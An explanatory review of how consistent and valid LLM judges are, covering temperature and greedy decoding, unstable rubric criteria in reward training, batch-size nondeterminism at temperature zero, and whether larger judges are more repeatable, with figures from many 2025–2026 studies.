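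In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark physics answers, essays and plots. In pilot work, changing the temperature did not affect the marks, so they used a temperature of 0 for the main experiments. Marks had little room to vary on the 1,151 school and textbook questions, because most were worth one or two marks and the judges could award only whole marks.

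Written reasoning had a much larger effect on the same questions. Without the solution in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's average error was 18.5% of the available marks when it gave only a mark, and 10.8% when it was told to reason step by step first, still at temperature 0. With the solution, reasoning cut the error from 11.2% to 6.6%. A separate DeepSeek model that always reasons before answering did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning when neither had the solution (10.3%), but worse when both had it (12.5%), so more reasoning doesn't always help.

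### Criteria that change from run to run

A rubric divides one score into many small decisions, some of which can be much less stable than others. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in rubric scores used as rewards for training a language model, where it can do lasting damage. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked every response five times on each criterion, and training then favoured the responses with above-average scores.

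If the judge's marks on a criterion are coin flips, some responses will still pass four times out of five and others only once, so training rewards luck. A criterion counted as unstable if the judge contradicted itself on more than about a quarter of the responses. Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and a smaller share on PRBench, a set of expert-written tasks in finance and law.

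To filter out unreliable criteria, the team compares two kinds of variance. The first, σ²_B, is the variance between responses in the probability of passing, and reflects real differences in how the judge sees them. The other, σ²_W, is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same response, or judge noise. Averaging K verdicts divides the noise by K, so the reliability of the average is

ρ = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W / K)

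Two criteria can each pass half the time overall but have very different values of ρ. If half the responses have a 90% chance of passing the first criterion and the rest have a 10% chance, then σ²_B is 0.16, σ²_W is 0.09, and ρ with five verdicts is 0.90. If the chances for the second criterion are 60% and 40%, then σ²_B is 0.01, σ²_W is 0.24, and ρ with five verdicts is 0.17. With a single verdict per response, the two criteria would be indistinguishable because both would show the same mix of passes and fails.

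A direct estimate of ρ from 16 responses with five verdicts each is noisy, so the team fits a statistical model to the counts and calculates the probability that ρ is at least one half. The filter drops a criterion if this probability is below 55%, but keeps criteria with large weights or too little data regardless of the probability. A criterion with some judge noise can still pass the filter if it separates good responses from bad ones clearly enough.

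The filter improved the trained models. On HealthBench, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 49.7% after training with the filter and 46.2% without it. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%. A stricter filter, with a threshold of 70%, removed about a quarter of the criteria and also did worse than no filter, at 44.6%. These scores come from the same judge model that supplied the rewards, but experts who compared responses without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the filtered version in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the unfiltered version in 9.

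Scores also varied when the team had three newer judges grade the same 100 PRBench responses four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times for 76% of the responses, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%. The average standard deviation of a response's score ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 5.4 for DeepSeek.

### Greedy decoding and agreement with experts

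Yin and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with those of human experts, under greedy decoding and at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Agreement with the experts rose with effort. Greedy decoding made the verdicts more stable, but agreement was more than 15% lower than at high effort on both benchmarks.

The paper doesn't specify whether this means 15 percentage points or a relative drop of 15%. Points are more likely, because the team writes other point differences with a percent sign and adds "relative" when they mean a ratio. Elsewhere they report 72% agreement for this judge on PRBench. If that was its agreement at high effort, a 15-point drop would leave 57%, and a relative drop of 15% would leave 61%.

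A more serious problem is that the paper lists greedy decoding as an alternative to the three effort settings but doesn't give the effort used for the greedy run. If that run used little or no reasoning, the comparison changed both the decoding method and the amount of reasoning. This could matter a lot, since in the physics results reasoning cut DeepSeek's marking error by about two fifths with the temperature fixed at 0. Without a comparison of greedy and sampled verdicts at the same effort, the 15% is weak evidence that greedy decoding itself makes a judge less valid.

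The paper also reports that gpt-oss-120b's agreement with experts on PRBench rises from 72% to 96% with the filter, but the filter can't account for the whole gain. Experts could label a criterion "pass", "fail" or "drop" in the filtered comparison, but only "pass" or "fail" in the unfiltered one. Pass-or-fail mistakes fell from 27.8% of all decisions to 1.8%, although the filter dropped only about 15% of the decisions. Even if every dropped decision had been a mistake, mistakes would still make up nearly 13% of all decisions. Either the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must also have changed between the two comparisons.

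### Why the experiments differ

Temperature can change a verdict only if the judge model splits its probability between different verdicts. A physics question worth one mark usually has a clear right answer, so the judge puts nearly all its probability on one score and sampling rarely picks another. Whether a medical reply shows enough empathy is less clear, so the judge's probability is split more evenly. The scale also matters, because a judge that consistently rates an answer as good may still split its probability between a 7 and an 8.

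The ICC in the grading-scale study can hide such uncertainty, because the 150 items came from six very different tasks and their scores were widely spread. Changing a few items' scores by half a point barely affects the ICC, even if it would change the winner of a close comparison.

Reasoning probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of MT-Bench results. Qwen3-32B gave three identical verdicts 61% of the time at a temperature of 0.6, so two of its runs agreed at most 74% of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B reached 90% to 96% in the pairwise format at the higher temperature of 1.0. Qwen3-32B reasons at length before it answers, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave a short explanation or none. The models and the selection of conversations also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

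The results also depend on whether greedy decoding is compared with one sampled verdict or with several combined. Suppose a judge writes only "pass" or "fail", and on each of 100 difficult criteria it gives the more likely verdict a probability of 70%. The more likely verdict is right on 60 of them.

| Method | Expected number right |
|---|---|
| One sampled verdict | 54 |
| Majority vote of three samples | 56 |
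| Greedy decoding | 60 |

Greedy decoding does better here, and adding more votes only brings the sampled result closer to 60. But greedy decoding makes the same 40 mistakes in every run, so repeating the judgment would never reveal them. Its advantage is also small when few verdicts are in doubt, which fits the tiny differences that Li, Sleem and colleagues found between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.0.

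When the judge reasons before giving its verdict, greedy decoding may not return the most probable verdict. A vote over several samples can do better than greedy decoding, as it did for DeepSeek and Qwen3 on SummaC. Llama's gain from voting is harder to explain this way because its prompt asked for a single number, though its accuracy varied the most between runs. With numerical scores, averaging the samples also breaks ties, so it can beat greedy decoding even without reasoning.

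## Why scores still change at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, and in Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's experiment the same prompt always produced the same output. But on a server that handles many users' requests at once, a judge model can give the same answer different scores because rounding errors slightly change the probabilities it computes.

### From a rounding error to a different score

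Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

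A language model computes each logit from a huge number of such sums. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch's size. Each core of the chip can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so a kernel may then split a sum into parts and combine the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

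Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to batch size, which developers can't control because it depends on how many other people are using the server. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would repeat its outputs. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip also gives exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work.

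Such small errors change the output only if two tokens are almost tied. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. Suppose a judge model gives the scores "3" and "4" a logit of 12.5 each. If rounding raises one logit by one step, the probabilities change from 50% each to 51.6% and 48.4%, and greedy decoding picks the score with the higher logit. In another batch, rounding might raise the other logit instead. If the judge had given "4" a probability of 90%, a change this small would not affect the output.

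Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens can change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so most of the differences must have arisen later.

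A judge model that writes only a score has one or a few tokens that can change, and an explanation adds many more. This may be why explanations made judges less consistent in Li, Sleem and colleagues' experiment, even at a temperature of 0.01.

Hardware can also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on mathematics and programming problems varied between combinations, especially for models that reason at length. Using 32-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors, almost eliminated the variation.

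### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one processes the token. The two experts have different weights, so the layer's output can change by much more than the original error.

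Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch. If other users' tokens reach an expert's limit, the system may send a token to another expert or skip that expert, so the output depends directly on what else is in the batch.

Mixture-of-experts models can still be repeatable. After Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels used to run Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, all 1,000 of its texts about Feynman were identical.

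### What repeatable output costs

The replacement kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they give up some shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

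LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The mode reduced the average slowdown from deterministic inference to about 34%. In the hardest test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also makes sampling at higher temperatures repeatable if the developer fixes the seed, but it didn't support mixture-of-experts models at release.

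The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

*CoRun* (2026) offers a faster approach. Most standard kernels already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same, so the server can keep these fast kernels and pad its batches to fixed shapes. *Vosti* (2026) points out that kernels are only part of the problem. Servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse stored results from earlier requests, and these steps have to be repeatable too.

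These methods mainly help developers who run their own judge model, since users of a commercial interface usually can't choose its kernels. They also don't resolve near-ties. A judge that assigns almost equal probabilities to a 3 and a 4 will still do so, but it will return the same score every time.

### How often scores change

In some experiments, little variation remains at temperature zero. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a judge model to score responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero.

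Borderline cases are less stable. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested aisev, an open-source tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a judge model to decide whether responses pass safety tests. The tool didn't set a temperature, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0. On some items close to the pass mark, up to about 50% of verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs, about what coin flips would give.

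Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts change less often but didn't stop them from changing. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, under five sampling configurations. One or two of the seven test items (14% to 29%) still got different verdicts with top_k set to 1, which allows only the most probable token. Sampling can't explain those changes, so the probabilities themselves must have changed between calls. Tamba used items that were already borderline, so the result doesn't show how often verdicts would change in an ordinary safety test.

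In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five judge models score answers from a company's chatbot. The judges wrote out their reasoning before each score, and rated every answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Lau ran each judge ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

Completeness scores varied the most. Lowering the temperature made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini clearly more consistent and cut the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores to almost zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1. No model's average scores changed much with temperature.

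Some of this variation may come from formatting errors and the scoring prompt rather than the judges' assessments of the answers. Lau reports that the models sometimes didn't follow the required output format, which led to miscalculated or invalid scores. The prompt also told judges to give 0 on every criterion if an answer amounted to "I don't know". An answer explaining why the chatbot can't help could therefore get 0 on everything or be scored normally, depending on whether the judge applied that rule. For one such answer, about a diagram that the chatbot couldn't provide, Gemini gave a completeness score of 1 and GPT-4o gave 0.5, although a strict reading of the prompt would give 0.

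Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found much more stable verdicts. They had 12 judge models label 534 items five times at temperature zero, with three prompts. Most tasks were about safety, such as judging whether a response was harmful or revealed personal information, and the judges chose between two labels. Even the least stable combination of model and prompt had 95.54% agreement between runs.

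An agreement of 95.54% would mean that the least stable judge changed its verdict at least once on about 40 to 60 of the 534 items. This assumes that percent agreement is the average over all ten pairs of the five runs, as it usually is. If one run differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree, which gives the upper estimate of 60 items. If the runs split three to two, six pairs disagree, which gives the lower estimate of 40.

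The smaller models' scores varied somewhat less than those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that a mixture-of-experts design might explain the variation in commercial models, but it can't explain the variation in Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't use that design.

### Clear and borderline cases

| | Tamba | Lau | Biskupski and Kleber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 7 borderline safety items | Answers from a company chatbot | 534 items, mostly about safety |
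| Possible scores | Pass or fail | Any number from 0 to 1 | Two labels |
| Result at temperature zero | 1 or 2 items changed | Variation in most models, especially for completeness | At least 95.54% agreement |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring scale. A slight change in a judge's assessment can turn 0.8 into 0.85, but it rarely changes which of two labels the judge assigns. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because Lau measured the spread of scores, while Biskupski and Kleber measured exact agreement.

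The tasks also differ, since completeness is more a matter of opinion than whether a response gives instructions for a crime. Biskupski and Kleber also started with 37 models and, before measuring stability, dropped those that did poorly on accuracy or formatting or were too slow. A judge that gets most items right probably has few near-ties.

How close an item is to the boundary between labels probably matters most. In the bfloat16 example, a one-step error could change the verdict only if the judge's probability for one label was between about 48% and 52%. Few items in a typical test set would fall in that range, but a set of borderline items could contain many. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) gives the same explanation for safety judges that changed their votes at temperature zero. A changed vote may mean only that the judge considers two responses about equally safe. The paper recommends repeating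 such judgments and averaging them.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found a similar pattern when they swapped the order of two texts. They used school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text after the swap in 96% of pairs that were far apart in the ranking, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Swapping texts changes the prompt, so it disturbs the judge far more than rounding does. Still, the result shows that a judge's overall consistency depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains.

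Mistakes on close pairs also affect a ranking less, because the two texts belong near each other. But with a pass mark, a close judgment can decide whether a system passes.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Developers can't request greedy decoding from some newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject requests that set the temperature or the related settings top_p and top_k. Anthropic had removed all three from the main request methods in its Python software in August. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also dropped the temperature setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts a temperature setting, since a November release note describes how a non-default temperature affects its text watermark.

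OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An old evaluation script that sets the temperature to zero will therefore still run, but the setting will have no effect, and the developer may not notice.

For several OpenAI models, whether developers can set the temperature to zero depends on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none". The same restriction applies to token probabilities, which developers need for a probability-weighted mean. A user on OpenAI's forum reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because their default reasoning settings differ (*New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by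 rejecting models*). GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message posted in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

Developers who use these models as judges often have to choose between reasoning and a low temperature. They can't make that choice with Claude Opus 5.5 because Anthropic doesn't let them turn off its reasoning.

These changes can also force a project to switch judges partway through. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, graded 16 models' answers with Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 and the last four models' answers with Claude Opus 4.8. Other judges regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with 89% to 94% of the original grades. Spörer concludes that the results weren't due to the judge's version, but some differences between models are smaller than the 6% to 11% disagreement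 between judges. For example, Kimi K2.6, graded by the newer judge, scored 83.5%, which is 1.5 points higher than GLM 5, graded by the older one.

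## Are larger judges more repeatable?

Within a model family, larger judges usually give the same verdict more often when two answers swap places, but they are not reliably more consistent when a developer reruns the same prompt. In the largest study so far, the most repeatable judge had only 8 billion parameters.

"Consistency" has three meanings in this research:

- **On a rerun**, the judge gives the same verdict to exactly the same prompt.
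- **After a swap**, the judge picks the same answer when the two answers change places. The position flip rate counts the failures.
- **Across a set of answers**, the verdicts fit into one ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

The software often records a tie when swapping the order of two answers changes which one the judge prefers. A judge that always picks the first answer then fails every swap test but still produces a perfectly coherent ranking, because all the answers are tied.

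### The 21-judge study

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences from MT-Bench, 2,981 pairs in shuffled order from RewardBench, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Every judge ran at temperature zero. The team switched off built-in reasoning as far as each provider allowed, so the same models might behave differently with reasoning on. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' labels from one verdict per pair. To measure repeatability, they ran 17 of the judges three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with each pair in both orders, and disabled caching so the system couldn't return a stored answer.

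The table covers 11 of the 17. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha across reruns, and kappa is chance-corrected agreement with the labels.

| Judge model | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
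| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.947 | 0.920 | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
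| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.915 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.892 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest rerun alpha on both benchmarks, but on JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 36.7% of pairs, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a swap changes the verdict, the judge can be right in only one of the two orders. Qwen's accuracy on JudgeBench, averaged over both orders, could therefore be at most 82%, however stable its reruns were.

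GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini came out in the same month, and the full model was more repeatable on all four measures. Claude Opus 4.6 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four, although their flip rates on MT-Bench were almost equal. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so both comparisons assume that the more expensive model is the larger one.

Price is a reasonable guide to model size within one company's range, but not between companies. At the time of the study, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15 per million input tokens, less than the smaller Qwen 3 8B at $0.20. Release dates are no better a guide, since GPT-5.4-mini came out 12 days after GPT-5.4.

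The choice of benchmark strongly affects how the judges compare. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas fall between 0.376 and 0.511, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places. The paper's results section also gives 15, but its abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Flip rates also depend on the benchmark, with 13 of the 17 judges flipping more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

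Norman and colleagues also report each judge's "position bias", which is how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench is from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large gap within one family. But these figures don't fit the flip rates, which are safer to rely on. Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% could move the share of wins by at most 0.095, even if every flipped verdict favoured the same position, yet its reported bias is 0.192. Ties may explain the difference. If the formula counts a tie as a comparison that the first answer didn't win, a judge that declares many ties will look biased even if it treats both positions alike.

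### Reruns in other studies

Other rerun experiments at temperature zero don't favour large judges either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a more expensive tier, changed 5% to 10%. These changes altered the Sonnet judges' lists of the top three or top five models in about half of all pairs of runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts, but its top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten runs.

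Ayyagari can't separate the effects of the models from those of the software that served them. Norman and colleagues found Haiku only slightly less repeatable than Sonnet 4.6, so the large gap on Google's platform may not hold elsewhere.

Two small judges can also differ a lot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had rerun flip rates of about 13% to 14% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%, though the test had only 29 questions. In the five-run experiment by Biskupski and Kleber, Gemma2 9B was steadier than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

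Haldar and Hockenmaier concluded the opposite, that rerun reliability improves in newer and larger models. Their results support this for newer models but not for larger ones, because the older Llama 3.1 70B was less repeatable than Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Their figures also include sampling noise.

### Stable for a bad reason

A small judge can be very repeatable because its verdicts depend little on the answers. Suppose a judge gives the first position a probability of 95% whatever the two answers contain. Rounding errors can't change its verdict because the probability is never near 50%. When two answers are equally good, a better judge will often give each a probability near 50%, so it can be less repeatable than the small judge on those pairs.

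Qwen 3 8B partly fits this description. Its verdicts agree almost perfectly across reruns, but it has one of the highest flip rates in the study. Its kappa of 0.406 on MT-Bench shows that it does take the answers into account.

Claude Haiku 4.5 may be another case. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on pairs of news summaries before and after swapping the order of the summaries. Position affected Haiku's verdict in 908 cases. In 794 of these, Haiku chose the second summary both times, and in one it chose the first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and they were less one-sided. A strong position bias could help explain why Haiku barely changed its verdicts in Ayyagari's reruns, but nobody has tested its position bias and repeatability on the same task.

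The position a judge favours can change with the task. Brocai and Becker had GPT-5.4-mini compare student essays as well as school texts. When swapping the order of two texts changed its verdict, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% of the time on the essays. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its verdicts on another.

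When a judge scores one answer at a time, a fixed preference for certain scores has the same effect. A judge that gives every answer 80 out of 100 is perfectly repeatable. Tiwari's two small judges were less extreme, but they show how far stability and accuracy can separate. Each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Judge model | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error |
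|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points too high |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain the low correlations, because their own scores correlated at 0.967 on average.

### A 4-billion-parameter judge against a 30-billion one

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a benchmark that tests judges' consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

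Sage's first measure, pair instability, is the share of pairs whose two verdicts don't match when the order is swapped. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so this measure includes some random variation as well as position bias. The second measure, ranking violations, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Three of the 13 general-purpose judges came from the Qwen3 family:

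| Judge model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Instability, hard, no explanation | Ranking violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 12.6% | 38.8% | 38.6% | 6.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 16.2% | 41.3% | 64.9% | 6.44 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.8% | 33.1% | 35.0% | 5.18 |

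The 4-billion-parameter judge was more stable than the 30-billion one on both sets. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because each model's overall instability had a standard deviation below 0.3 percentage points over ten repetitions, and the smaller model was more stable at all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that larger judges aren't more stable. The three models do become more stable as the number of parameters used per token increases, but with only three models, that could be a coincidence.

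The prompt affected the 30-billion-parameter judge's repeatability more than its size did. Judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, the 30-billion judge's instability on the hard set rose from 41% to 65%, while the 4-billion judge's hardly changed.

The Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison of size without the complication of mixture-of-experts designs. On the easy set, the 7-billion-parameter model was more stable than the 3-billion one, with an instability of 43% against 53%. On the hard set it was less stable, at 82% against 69%. A judge that treated both positions alike could not exceed 67%, even if it guessed at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Both models must therefore have favoured a position on the hard set, the larger one more strongly.

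Size tracks stability even less consistently across model families. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had an instability of 46% on the hard set, higher than Qwen3-4B's. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick the better of two summaries, with no ties allowed. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of the pairs and gpt-oss-120b on 24%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found more severe position bias in models below 32 billion parameters, but it studied multiple-choice options and the order of information in a prompt, so its results may not carry over to judging.

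Sage's instability figures for people and models aren't directly comparable. Different people judged the two orders, so the human figure, 33% on a sample of the hard set, measures disagreement between people. The models' figures, including 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge, measure how often each model disagreed with itself.

Counting ranking violations adds little to these results, because every pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change before it can fit any ranking. Qwen3-4B had mismatched verdicts on an average of 5.82 of the 15 pairs per question (38.8%), which accounts for nearly all of its 6.08 violations.

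### Two sizes in each of three families

Brocai and Becker had six judges, two from each of three model families, compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays. In the table, "consistency" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same text when the two were swapped. "Far pairs" are the quarter of pairs that people rated furthest apart, and "ranking" is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

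| Judge model | School texts: consistency | Far pairs | Ranking | Essays: consistency | Far pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 92% | 0.755 | 78% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 97% | 0.788 | 83% | 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 46% | 0.676 | 34% | 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 96% | 0.830 | 84% | 95% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 90% | 0.691 | 79% | 85% | 0.677 |
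| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 96% | 0.825 | 73% | 84% | 0.674 |

In the two families with published sizes, the larger judge was more consistent on both tasks. The gain was about 5 points for Ministral and 50 or more for Gemma. The GPT models have undisclosed sizes and didn't allow greedy decoding, which the other four models used. Their difference in consistency on school texts was too small to distinguish from chance, and the cheaper nano model was more consistent on essays.

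Gemma 3 4B nearly always chose the first text when its verdicts conflicted, yet its ranking of the school texts was almost as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each text i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

If two texts differ in strength by 0.2, the stronger one wins 55% of the time, and two independent verdicts conflict almost half the time. If they differ by 3, the stronger one wins 95% of the time, and two verdicts conflict only 9% of the time. A wrong verdict on texts that differ by 3 is also much stronger evidence against the correct ranking. Gemma's conflicting verdicts cancel out as ties, and its remaining verdicts are enough to put most texts roughly in order.

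Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation for overall consistency was 0.56, which could be due to chance in such a small sample. Even the 0.90 is uncertain, because the 12 points come from only six judges. Still, a developer who wants to rank many systems has reason to check consistency on far pairs separately. Choosing between two similar systems requires a judge that is consistent on close pairs.

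### Whether the verdicts form a ranking

The clearest effect of size appears in ranking coherence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama judges compare sets of four or five answers, in both orders, and recorded conflicting verdicts as ties. They then counted the sets that contained at least one contradiction:

| Judge model | Sets of four | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
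| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |

Larger models aren't more coherent in every family. Gemma 2 27B was more inconsistent than Gemma 2 9B. Training also matters. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning contradicted itself in 64.0% of the sets of five, compared with 37.0% for the original.

Most of these contradictions involve ties. The judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. A verdict that flips after a swap becomes a tie, so position bias directly affects this measure. Brocai and Becker found a correlation of 0.93 between the two kinds of inconsistency, and no cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They point out that a contradiction with ties can be reasonable. A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with only the difference between A and C large enough for the judge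 to detect.

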